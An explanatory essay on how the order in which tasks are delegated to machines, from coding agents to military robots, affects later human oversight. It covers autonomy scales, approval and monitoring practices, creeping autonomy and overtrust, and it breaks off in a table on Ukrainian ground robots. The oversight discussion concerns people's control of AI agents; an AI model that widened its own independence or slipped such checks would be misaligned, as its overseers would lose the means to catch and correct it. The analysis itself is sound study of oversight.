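# How the choice of which tasks get delegated first shapes later oversight of autonomous systems

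## What does it mean to delegate a task to a machine?

Delegating a task to a machine means giving it work that a person would otherwise do, with some freedom over how to do it. Armies, factories and software firms have all delegated tasks gradually, and the early tasks differ from the later ones in how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone can check the result. The order in which a kind of machine receives its tasks is its delegation sequence. People who supervise a machine on its early tasks carry their habits to the later ones, and researchers disagree about whether those habits help or harm.

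The amount of work people delegate to machines varies widely. A bomb disposal technician behind cover watches through the camera of a tracked robot, such as the British Wheelbarrow or the American TALON, and uses a joystick to control its every movement towards a suspect parcel. A programmer, by contrast, can type a request to a coding agent (a program built on a language model that can edit files and run commands), go to lunch, and return an hour later to find that it has changed forty files. Runs of that length were rare at the start of 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, and about one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

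The robot keeps the technician away from the blast but takes over none of the judgement, so using it barely counts as delegation. The programmer, by contrast, has handed over hundreds of mostly small decisions without knowing in advance what they would be.

### Stakes, independence and remote control

The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) counts the transfer of authority and responsibility as part of delegation. It describes tasks by eleven characteristics. Two of them, how much harm a failure would do and how hard it would be to undo, together make up the stakes. An email, for example, can be deleted while it is a draft but not unsent once a customer has read it. Another characteristic, verifiability, is how easy it is to check the result. Software can easily check a formal mathematical proof, whereas open-ended research needs either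 a delegate one already trusts or a lot of expensive human labour.

Independence is how much the machine decides and does without a person's approval. It differs from reach, which is the range of things the machine has permission to access. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital-sector regulator, IMDA, separates the two, and the 2025 essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* illustrates the difference. An agent that can only operate a calculator has very little reach, but it has a lot of independence if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. An agent that has dozens of tools but stops to consult its user has more reach and less independence.

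Under remote control, a person decides each action and the machine carries it out at a distance. Even a sophisticated machine has almost no independence under this arrangement and can do little if it loses the signal. Edwards, in *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, describes how operators at the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant steered PackBot robots through areas too radioactive for people. Walls and radiation interfered with the radio link, and fibre-optic cables, the alternative, snagged on rubble.

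The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out, which would include a thermostat. The meaning of "autonomy" is disputed. Edwards, a Royal Air Force officer, starts from the Greek for "self-governing" and concludes that no system that people program and send on a mission is autonomous. In his view, most systems called autonomous are really highly automated ones. The Pentagon uses a looser definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention. Oversight is the ability of a person or organisation to notice, stop and correct what a machine does. For that purpose, the label matters less than knowing which decisions go ahead without anyone's approval.

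### Scales of independence

The best-known attempt to grade independence came out of undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of vehicles that search for and recover objects underwater, and set out ten ways of dividing the job between operator and computer. In the wording that later became standard, the computer:

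1. offers no help, so that the person decides and does everything;
2. offers a complete set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts;
7. acts, then always informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only on request;
9. acts, and informs the person only if it decides to;
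10. decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

If the operator doesn't respond, for example because they have dozed off, the machine halts at level 5 but proceeds at level 6.

A single scale of automation doesn't show which parts of a task the machine performs. A machine may collect and analyse information entirely by itself and still leave the choice of action to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore proposed in 2000 to grade automation separately at four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

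*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five roles for the user. An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any moment. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent leads, and may be unable to take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for something consequential. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. This approver does much less than the person at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, who approves every action, so two firms could both report that "a human approves" and mean quite different amounts of supervision.

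The essay's main argument is that developers choose how independent an agent is, and that its capability does not determine that choice. The same weapon, for example, can operate at several levels of independence, depending on policy. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the American firm Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as operator-supervised, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each engagement.

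### In the loop and on the loop

Military and policy writers usually describe delegation in terms of a "loop", the cycle of decision and action. A human is "in the loop" if the machine must wait for a person's approval before acting, and "on the loop" if the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. Human Rights Watch applied these terms to weapons in 2012. Its *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, matches "on the loop" weapons to those the Pentagon calls human-supervised.

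In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should drop the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", because which one applies depends on how the process is defined. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one in front. The driver, who steers and switches the system on and off, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is holding speed and distance. The same problem arises with the coding agent. The programmer who must accept the finished changes is in the loop if the process is the whole assignment, but if each command counts as its own process, nobody is in or on the loop while the programmer is at lunch. DiNapoli also objects that being "in the loop" requires no minimum contribution, so someone who clicks "yes" without reading still formally qualifies. The terms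 remain usable as long as one states which action the person approves or watches.

### Four forms of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary, and they measure its success by the harm it prevents. Oversight can happen before an action, during it, after it, or at intervals across many actions.

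Approval before an action is the most direct form of oversight. In software, the agent usually requests permission through an approval prompt, and users can change their settings to see fewer of these prompts. IMDA advises organisations to require approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible steps or unusual behaviour.

Monitoring a system while it works suits actions that come too fast or too often to approve one by one. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer must both understand when to act and have the power to do so; responsibility without that power gives the organisation an illusion of control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly calls for reviewers to have logs and test results while the system is running, and possibly the authority to suspend it.

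Review after the fact works when the damage can still be undone. The programmer back from lunch can read the changed files and discard them, but the technician cannot undo a detonation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) applies this reasoning to agents that send emails, move money or alter live databases. It argues that where an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk, later review alone is not enough, and someone must be able to step in beforehand. Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. Only 0.8 percent of the nearly one million agent actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, though Anthropic's own model classified them, and a small share of actions can still account for most of the possible harm.

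A periodic audit examines patterns over weeks or months, so it can detect a slow decline in quality that no single review would reveal. It can also examine the overseers, as IMDA recommends. For example, a month of records would show that a programmer grants every request within a second, a habit that can't be seen in any one change.

### Four ways delegation can widen

Delegation can grow when people give a machine a new task, raise the stakes of its tasks, give it more independence, or put more machines under one person. Each of these can happen without the others.

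| What changes | Bomb disposal robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| New task | The robot that examined parcels now also inspects parked cars, under the same joystick | The agent that fixed bugs now also writes tests, with the same prompts |
| Higher stakes | The parcel lies outside a hospital instead of in an empty field | The agent fixes the same kind of bug in a live payment system instead of a practice copy |
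| More independence | The robot drives itself back when the radio link fails | The agent stops asking before each command |
| More machines per person | One technician steers two robots by turns | One programmer runs five agents, each still asking permission |

Stakes and independence are also separate in real deployments. Anthropic had its model score agents' actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

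In practice, adding agents creates pressure to give each one more autonomy. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management research for the number of agents that one person can oversee without too much fatigue or error. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by the software engineer Osmani, treats the number of agents as a separate scale, from a single agent to a standing queue of work in which the person steps in only when something fails. A programmer with five agents faces five streams of prompts, and the obvious way to reduce them is to let each agent ask less often. Through small steps like this, all five can end up running unattended without anyone having decided that they should, a process known as creeping autonomy. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, assumes without measurement that organisations under pressure to produce will "ratchet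 delegation upward", and tells teams to keep a register of what they have delegated and why.

### Trust, and two rival predictions

A person's trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is on a given task, and overtrust is trust that exceeds that reliability. Reliability depends on the task as well as the machine, so a month of renaming variables without error is little evidence that an agent can restructure a customer database. Trust transfer is a change in a person's trust in a machine on one task after seeing it do another, and it can be warranted or not.

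A supervisor is complacent when they check a machine less than its known failure rate and the stakes warrant. Checking less is sensible if the machine has improved or its mistakes do little harm, since the supervisor can spend the time elsewhere. IMDA warns of the closely related "automation bias", a tendency to over-trust a system, which grows stronger when the system has performed reliably in the past. Delegating low-stakes tasks first can strengthen this bias by producing a long run of easy successes.

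The first of two hypotheses is that early delegation breeds overtrust. It predicts that checking will fall faster than the risk, meaning the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause. Suppose an agent makes 40 errors in every 1,000 actions, and a programmer checks 800 of the actions and catches every error among them. Eight errors get through. The agent then improves to 20 errors per 1,000, and the harm from each error stays the same, so the risk halves. If the programmer also halves the checking, to 400 actions, 12 errors get through. With only 100 checks, 18 do. In this example, more errors get through even when checking falls only in proportion to the risk, and the hypothesis predicts a steeper fall. The clearest case would be a switch from easy work to a riskier task, with checking staying at the level set during the easy work.

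That arithmetic assumes that the programmer picks actions to examine at random. The rival hypothesis is that early delegation teaches supervision. People who have watched a machine fail at low-stakes tasks learn where it fails, so they can check those places instead of choosing at random. If this is right, experienced people will catch more of the errors that matter than newcomers do, even if they examine fewer actions in all. An experimenter could test this by planting known errors of differing severity in the same body of work and recording which ones each group finds.

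Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let more actions through without individual approval and also interrupted the agent more often. Those users may have learned which actions to check, or they may have stopped reading and stepped in only after something visibly went wrong. Counting approvals cannot show which explanation is right. Experienced users are also the people who kept using the tool, perhaps because it suited their work from the start, so a fair test would follow the same people over time or assign the early experience at random.

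## Why are some tasks handed over first?

Some tasks go to machines early because they are dangerous or tedious for people, or expensive to staff. Others go early because their results are easy to check, their mistakes are easy to undo, or the people they affect don't object much. These reasons often conflict, so the stakes of an early task can be low or very high.

### Dull, dirty and dangerous

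Roboticists often describe the work that machines should take first as "dull, dirty and dangerous". The US Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) illustrates all three with examples from military flying. Its dull example is the 30-hour round trips that B-2 bomber crews flew from Missouri to Serbia in 1999, when their commanders worried mostly about fatigue. The dirty example is collecting radioactive samples from nuclear clouds minutes after a test explosion, which the Air Force and Navy did with unmanned aircraft from 1946 to 1948. The dangerous example is reconnaissance, in which an American group in North Africa lost a quarter of its pilots in the Second World War, compared with 5 percent of bomber crews over Germany.

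The office was arguing for unmanned aircraft, but its own examples complicate the rule. In 1948 the Air Force decided that the risk to aircrews in nuclear clouds was "manageable" and replaced the drones with pilots in 60-pound lead suits. The work was as dirty as before, but the Air Force had changed its mind about how much danger to accept. Some of those pilots later died, either because the suits trapped them after a crash or from long-term effects of radiation.

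In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane and captured the pilot. The United States stopped flying crewed missions over Soviet territory, and the Air Force developed drones to do the job. It lost seven of them over China between 1965 and 1971, and hardly anyone noticed. The office lists "lower political and human cost" among the advantages of unmanned aircraft, so weak public objection was a reason to use drones, as well as pilots' safety.

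The case for handing over dull work is partly about staffing. An earlier Pentagon plan, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *UAV Roadmap*, estimated that one unmanned sentry could survey the same area as ten or more human ones. The 2005 roadmap also says that machines sustain alertness better than people do. But the day-long drone flights it contrasts with the B-2 missions had human crews in the United States, and much of the relief from tedium came from having them work in four-hour shifts.

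Outsiders usually decide which work counts as dull. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) examined 919 robotics publications that use the phrase and found that only 2.7 percent defined any of its terms and 8.7 percent named specific jobs. Its worked example is refuse collection, where American workers are injured or fall ill at 3.6 times the national average rate. A truck with an automatic loading arm would spare them the heavy lifting, but it would also leave a single driver in the cab with a joystick. Collectors value the variety of the work and the company of their crew, so they may well object to a change that outsiders see as a kindness.

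### Fitts's list

A machine also has to be able to do the task. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce its eleven entries, which in shortened form are:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
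|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
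| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The list, read literally, recommends automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. Fitts and his co-authors qualified this by writing of "present-day machines" and admitting that they could not foresee what later ones would do. The left-hand column is now badly out of date, most obviously in the entry on long-term storage.

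The main criticism is that the list rests on the "substitution myth", critics' name for the belief that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods, two researchers on human error, argued that automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. For example, a controller whose computer spots conflicts between aircraft now has to check the computer. Much of that checking is repetitive and routine, the kind of work the list assigns to machines. Other critics object that the list is static, even though a person and a machine can pass a task back and forth as the workload changes, and that it omits motivation, cost and the surrounding organisation.

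De Winter and Dodou defend the list, though they think it is fairer to treat it as a theory that explains past decisions than as a manual for engineers. They say it captures the most important pattern in automation, that people automate a function when the machine outperforms them. That seems right, but ability alone can't explain the order in which tasks are handed over. Pilots replaced the sampling drones of 1948 even though the drones had not become any worse at flying through nuclear clouds. The list also leaves out how much harm an error would do and how anyone would find out about it.

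### Danger to the worker and stakes

The danger a task poses to the person doing it is separate from the stakes, as bomb disposal in Iraq shows. By 2006 insurgents were carrying out about 2,500 roadside bomb attacks a month, and a disposal team answered more than 600 calls in a typical tour. Brookings' *Robots at War*, from 2009, describes how one bomb destroyed a PackBot, a $150,000 robot about the size of a lawnmower. The team's commander found some comfort in not having to write to a dead soldier's mother.

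Bomb disposal was an early task for robots, even though the stakes could be very high. Losing a robot costs little, but a mishandled bomb in a crowded market could kill dozens of people. Armies could accept this risk partly because people controlled the robots remotely. Because of that remote control, years of successful bomb disposal are good evidence that the robot's tracks, camera and radio link work, but little evidence of how well a machine would make its own decisions.

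The 2005 roadmap names strikes and attacks on air defences as suitable for unmanned aircraft because such missions had the highest losses of crews and aircraft in Vietnam and the Arab-Israeli wars. By this reasoning, missions that endanger the crew should be handed over sooner, regardless of what a mistake would do to people on the ground. Office workers often face no physical risk, but their mistakes can still harm others. A bank clerk who wrongly approves a transfer, for example, can empty a customer's account.

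### Work that is easy to check and undo

Delegation to software agents began with programming, and danger to the worker hardly matters for most of these agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample from early 2026, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic attributes this to code being comparatively easy to test, since one can run it and see whether it works. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Most programming mistakes are also easy to reverse until the code goes live.

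Ease of checking is probably only part of the explanation. Software engineers were the first to build these agents, and they built them for their own work. Anthropic also counted individual actions, which inflates the share of fields like programming where a single job involves many edits. Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, so a program can pass every test and still expose customers' passwords.

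### What people want to delegate

Workers most want to hand over tasks that feel pointless. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, asked 202 American workers to rate how pointless 171 computer-based tasks felt, using a scale adapted from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". For each standard deviation increase in how pointless a task seemed, workers' desire to have AI do it rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and the amount of human involvement they thought it needed fell by 0.22 points. For such tasks, they preferred a fast, decisive agent and cared less whether it could explain itself.

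A task that feels pointless to the worker can still matter to someone else. Tasks that scored high for pointlessness included processing loan applications and reviewing legal documents. One nurse rated recording patients' vital signs as less meaningful than ordering diagnostic tests, yet a doctor may act on a wrongly recorded blood pressure. Ghia and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks can serve compliance or accountability, and that they measured only workers' beliefs about what AI can handle. If employers followed workers' preferences, they would delegate some high-stakes tasks early and check them less than necessary.

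The first tasks handed to AI may not be the pointless ones. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers and found that workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, autonomy and positive feelings. They more often associated the least exposed tasks with personal contact and relationships.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) studied delegation beyond paid work in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Each of 289 American adults considered nine scenarios, each from a different area of life, and chose how much of the task AI should do, from 0 for none to 4 for all of it. The average was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 1.95 for physical health and 1.51 for mental health. In almost a third of the mental health answers, people wanted AI to do nothing. Opinion was divided on personal finance, where people handed over the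 entire task in 17 percent of answers and none of it in 19 percent.

These averages suggest that people avoid delegating the tasks where mistakes would hurt most, but the statistical analysis gives this only limited support. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more delegation, compared with 0.07 for each point of expected savings. Delegation did not detectably vary with how much a task affected the well-being of people the respondent cared about. But the analysis adjusted for trust and area of life, which may account for much of the effect of stakes.

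In one survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted to delegate more of it, by 0.16 points. Using AI early may make people want to delegate more, or they may first try it on tasks they were already happy to give up, and one survey isn't enough to tell which. The respondents were also fairly keen on AI, with 62 percent viewing it positively.

Respondents described in their own words how AI should do a task. In 48 percent of answers they wanted it to carry out the work itself, and in 66 percent they wanted help or suggestions, with some answers including both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy". One respondent, for example, would let an agent find appointment times but not confirm one without approval. Yet in only 8.8 percent of answers did respondents explicitly say they wanted to keep review, approval or the final decision. The question didn't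 mention oversight, so many people may have taken their own final say for granted.

### What a clean record can show

Starting with easy tasks gives people a record to judge the machine by, and the order of the tasks determines what that record covers. Suppose an agent has completed *n* tasks without a failure, that the tasks are independent, and that each has the same probability *p* of failing. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the run, set that chance to 5 percent:

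(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a task is done *n* times without a failure, 3/*n* is a 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate, because at any higher rate a clean run would happen less than 5 percent of the time. This is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations, for use with more than 30 cases. After 60 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 5 percent.

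For an agent with no recorded failures in 10,000 low-stakes tasks, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03 percent. That record is impressive if someone would have noticed any failures. If a person checked only 1,000 of the tasks, chosen at random, then *n* is 1,000 and the bound rises to 0.3 percent. Starting with work that is easy to check therefore has an advantage, because people can check more of it. Independence matters too, because 10,000 reminders from one template may amount to only a handful of separate tests.

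The bound applies only to the kind of task in the record. If all 10,000 were meeting reminders, the agent's failure rate at repairing databases could be anything from zero to 100 percent. If 100 of them were database repairs, the bound for repairs would be 3/100, or 3 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for deciding when the chance of a new kind of failure is low enough to stop testing. The method allows the mix of tasks in testing to differ from the mix in use if the difference is known, but adjusting for that difference can't supply results for a task that nobody has tried.

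Even with the right task, what a test record can support depends on the conditions of use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, here one with four steps. The agent fails all ten trials at each step. If every failure in real use would send the agent back to the beginning, the record supports a claim, at 97.5 percent confidence, that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task in up to 169 attempts. If the agent would keep its progress after a failure, the same forty trials support that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at any step in real use than it was in the test, which the test does not check.

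Stakes matter even when the failure rate is the same. At a failure rate of 0.03 percent, a task on which an error costs $10 has an expected loss of 0.3 cents, or $30 over 10,000 tasks. If an error costs $10 million, the expected loss is $3,000 per task, or $30 million over 10,000. These figures are upper limits, and the true losses may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's overestimation compounds when people combine several such limits. The million-fold gap between the losses, however, comes entirely from the cost of an error. To bring the upper limit for the costlier task down to 0.3 cents, the agent would need to complete ten billion trials of that task without an error.

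## Did armed robots grow out of bomb disposal robots?

Some armed ground robots grew out of bomb disposal robots, but others did not. The American TALON roughly fits the account often given in popular histories, in which soldiers came to trust a machine that saved their lives and then put a gun on it. But armies were using remote-controlled vehicles to blow things up decades before anyone used one to make a bomb safe. Ukraine now runs tens of thousands of robot missions a month, and its armed robots did not grow out of bomb disposal either.

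If armed robots generally grew out of bomb disposal robots, they would be a strong example of success at one task opening the way to a deadlier one. An armed robot grew out of a bomb disposal robot if engineers reused the earlier robot's parts or design, or if the people who asked for the armed robot had the earlier one in mind. Its later date alone is weak evidence of either.

### Goliath

The earliest tracked remote-controlled vehicles were weapons. Standing Well Back's *Historical ROVs*, by a former British bomb disposal officer, traces them to two French designs of 1915, one of which was controlled by wire and could carry 200 kilograms of explosive. The French designer Adolphe Kégresse built another shortly before the Second World War. He supposedly threw his prototype into the Seine as German forces advanced on Paris, but the Germans got hold of it, or perhaps his blueprints, and used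 it to develop the Goliath.

The Goliath was 1.5 metres long, stood about knee-high and carried at least 60 kilograms of explosive. A soldier steered it with a joystick through a cable some 650 metres long. According to HistoryNet, two of the cable's three strands carried steering signals and the third detonated the explosive. German factories built more than 7,500 Goliaths for use against tanks, infantry and strongpoints.

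HistoryNet reports that fifty Goliaths took part in the assault on Warsaw's Old Town in August 1944, alongside Tiger tanks, assault guns and heavy artillery. The Germans lost some 270 tanks in the city's narrow, rubble-filled streets by the end of the uprising, so an uncrewed vehicle had an obvious appeal. But the Goliath was slow, and cutting its cable stopped it.

The Goliath was used to keep its operator out of danger, as bomb disposal robots later were, but it put other people's lives at stake. Killing under complete remote control was therefore one of the first tasks given to ground robots, rather than one they progressed to from harmless work.

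A British vehicle of 1940, of which Metropolitan-Vickers built fifty, was slightly more independent. It could explode on a signal from the operator or through a contact switch, which the operator could override. With the switch armed, the operator no longer chose when the vehicle exploded and could only prevent the explosion.

### The Wheelbarrow

HistoryNet calls the Goliath the precursor of modern robotic vehicles. If it had a direct descendant, the obvious candidate is the Wheelbarrow, which the British Army introduced in Northern Ireland in 1972.

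The British army arrived in Northern Ireland in 1969 unprepared for a bombing campaign. According to *The development of the British approach to IED disposal in Northern Ireland*, a Cranfield University thesis, its officers dealt with bombs by hand, alone or in pairs, much as their predecessors had in the nineteenth century. Twenty members of bomb disposal teams died during the conflict, most of them in the early 1970s.

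The Wheelbarrow's first job was to drag a car bomb to a place where it could explode more safely. According to the security trade magazine Intersec (2018), crews soon mounted disruptors on the vehicle, known as Pigstick and Hotrod, so that the operator could disable the bomb where it stood without walking up to it. A disruptor breaks a bomb apart before it can go off, in the Pigstick's case with a jet of water. Wheelbarrows also carried shotguns for breaking car windows and forcing doors.

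New Zealand's forces bought about nine of the machines in the late 1970s. *Purchase of robots 'insurance premium'*, a 1978 newspaper report by Mentiplay, explains that when someone still had to approach a bomb, the forces used two-man teams. The two men stayed connected by telephone and recorded each move, so that if one made a fatal mistake, the other would know not to repeat it.

A vehicle carrying a shotgun and explosives was literally armed. Early Wheelbarrows delivered explosive charges as often as disabling tools, according to Standing Well Back's *Goliath*, a post on the same former officer's blog. The Germans had also used the Goliath to drive a charge up to a target and set it off, though their targets were people and buildings rather than the parcels and cars targeted by operators in Northern Ireland.

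The argument that the Wheelbarrow descends from the Goliath rests on their similar appearance and a nickname. The tracks on the 1973 model had the same rhomboid shape as the Goliath's, and a press cutting from that year calls the British vehicle "Goliath". Mentiplay noticed an "uncanny resemblance". Standing Well Back considers three explanations: coincidence, a reference to the German machine by someone who had noticed the likeness, or British engineers who copied parts of the design and didn't disclose it later. British troops had captured Goliaths, so copying was possible. But Standing Well Back found no mention of a link in the official history, and engineers who need a low vehicle to carry a heavy load over rubble could easily design similar tracks independently.

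The robot was only part of what made bomb disposal safer. The Cranfield thesis examines every fatal incident and argues that the most important changes were conceptual. The army turned lessons from its casualties into principles and rules, and used them to teach its teams to outthink the bombers. If that is right, much of the skill of the people supervising the Wheelbarrow came from mistakes made in manual work before the machine existed.

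The Wheelbarrow did not become a weapon against people either, even after decades of success in bomb disposal. The British Army's *Engineering Equipment* lists a much-upgraded version, the Mk8b, as the main remote-controlled vehicle for its bomb disposal teams on operations.

### From TALON to SWORDS

The TALON, a bomb disposal robot made by the Massachusetts firm Foster-Miller, became a weapon. Its first military work, in Bosnia in 2000, was moving live munitions, and in Iraq it dealt with roadside bombs. Robert Quinn, who ran the TALON business, recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* that soldiers praised the robot, said their comrades were dying, and added, "let's put some weapons on it."

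Engineers from the company and from Picatinny Arsenal, an Army research centre in New Jersey, did so in six months for about $2 million. They called the result SWORDS. It carried a machine gun, cost $200,000, and used cameras and night-vision equipment that the Army already had. The operator, up to half a mile away, identified a target on a video screen and pressed a button to fire. The robot could not choose a target itself.

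This is the best-documented link in the history. The armed robot had the same chassis and manufacturer as the bomb disposal robot, and the people who requested it knew the bomb disposal version. Quinn was selling the robot, so his account of the soldiers' enthusiasm calls for some caution, but Anthony Sebasto, an Army technology manager, confirmed the time and the cost.

Soldiers' trust in the bomb disposal TALON also seems to have transferred to the armed version. They had good reason to think the robot was tough. A roadside bomb once blew one off the roof of a Humvee and into a river, and its crew opened the shrapnel-pocked control unit and drove the robot out. But that toughness was no evidence of how a powered gun turret would behave, because the bomb disposal version didn't have one.

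The TALON's main rival, iRobot's PackBot, had a less direct history. Defense One's *What Happens When Your Bomb-Defusing Robot Becomes a Weapon* traces it to a laboratory robot called Pebbles. A modified Pebbles won over American special forces in a reconnaissance exercise, where it approached parked aircraft and filmed a sign on fake nuclear missiles. The PackBot searched tunnels in Afghanistan in 2002 and became indispensable for bomb disposal only with the roadside bombs of Iraq. In 2007 iRobot released a robot with a gun that could fire 16 rounds a second, but nobody ever used it in the field.

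Ellen Purdy, who led the Pentagon's joint ground robotics programme during those wars, told Defense One that the PackBot was "instrumental" in opening the military to the idea of automating tasks. This is the most direct testimony that success in saving lives changed attitudes to robots in general. But it comes from one official, speaking years later about a programme she had run, and the military could be open to robots without wanting to arm them.

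### Three robots behind sandbags

In early 2005 the Army planned to send 18 SWORDS to Iraq that spring. It sent only three, in the summer of 2007. The Army kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags, and they apparently never fired in combat.

In *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, Quinn told Magnuson that safety concerns made senior Army leaders uncomfortable with sending the robots on combat missions. He complained that if a mobile gun could not move, the Army might as well put it on a tripod. He also described a vicious circle in which the Army hadn't worked out tactics for armed robots and couldn't do so until it had enough of them to train with.

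Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground combat systems, gave a technical reason at a robotics conference. He said the turret had moved without a command. The gun had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it". He blamed the speed of the project, which the Army had run as an urgent request without thorough engineering.

Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* reports a different account from Cynthia Black, a spokesperson for the manufacturer, Foster-Miller. She said there had been only three uncommanded movements: one caused by a loose wire, one by a broken solder joint, and one in which a motor burned out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. All three happened before the robot passed its safety certification, and the company had fixed the two electrical faults with double soldering and redundant circuits.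 Fahey himself then wrote in an email that SWORDS was still deployed and that the Army would expand its use of similar robots.

The two accounts agree that the robot had moved without a command, that the gun had not fired, and that the Army had not withdrawn the three machines from Iraq. They disagree about how much the faults mattered. If Black had the timing right, the Army knew about the faults, certified the robot anyway, and still wouldn't let it move around. The people who would have answered for an accident evidently did not consider certification enough.

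Their caution makes sense, because a loose wire on SWORDS could swing a machine gun towards friendly troops, while on an unarmed robot it might ruin an attempt to disable a bomb, usually with the crew at a safe distance. Fahey also warned that one really bad accident could keep armed robots out of the field for 10 to 20 years. The Army authorised the purchase of more SWORDS, but its acquisition office had not asked for the money.

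The episode does not fit well with the idea that early success breeds overtrust. According to Quinn, some soldiers who had worked with the TALON were ready to arm it immediately. But their superiors treated the armed version as new and unproven, and gave a handful of faults more weight than the TALON's years of good service in bomb disposal.

### Dallas, 2016

Other people have turned robots into weapons without a development programme. Defense One reports that in the mid-2000s, American soldiers in Iraq taped a Claymore mine to a small surveillance robot, drove it down an alley and killed a man.

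Police in Dallas did something similar in July 2016. A gunman who had shot police officers, killing five, barricaded himself inside a college building. The police chief asked his tactical team for a plan that would not put anyone else in the line of fire. Within 30 minutes the team had brought up a Remotec Andros, a robot the department had bought for bomb disposal. Officers attached a pound of C4 explosive to its arm, drove it down the hallway towards the gunman and set off the charge, which killed him. According to Defense One, this was the first time anyone had used a robot, including a drone, to kill a person on American soil.

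The robot in Dallas was no more independent than earlier bomb disposal robots. People chose the target, steered the machine and detonated the explosive. The task was different and the stakes were higher, but the physical operation was old, since Wheelbarrows were already carrying explosive charges to their targets in the early 1970s. Only a rule about what police may use robots for, rather than a limit on how much a robot may decide for itself, could have affected the plan.

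Dallas is therefore a documented case of a bomb disposal robot very quickly becoming a weapon. However, this use was improvised in an emergency and left the machine unchanged.

### Ukraine's ground robots

In Ukraine the pressure to use ground robots came from supply. Small attack drones have made the strip along the front line too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, but soldiers there still need ammunition, food and water, and the wounded still need a way out. Ukrainian units began sending robots instead. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) counts their supply and evacuation missions from January to August 2026, and Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, gives the ministry's total for October:

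| Month in 2026 | Missions | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | n/a |
| February | 7,960 | 6 percent |
| March | 9,072 | 14 percent |
| April | 11,028 | 22 percent |
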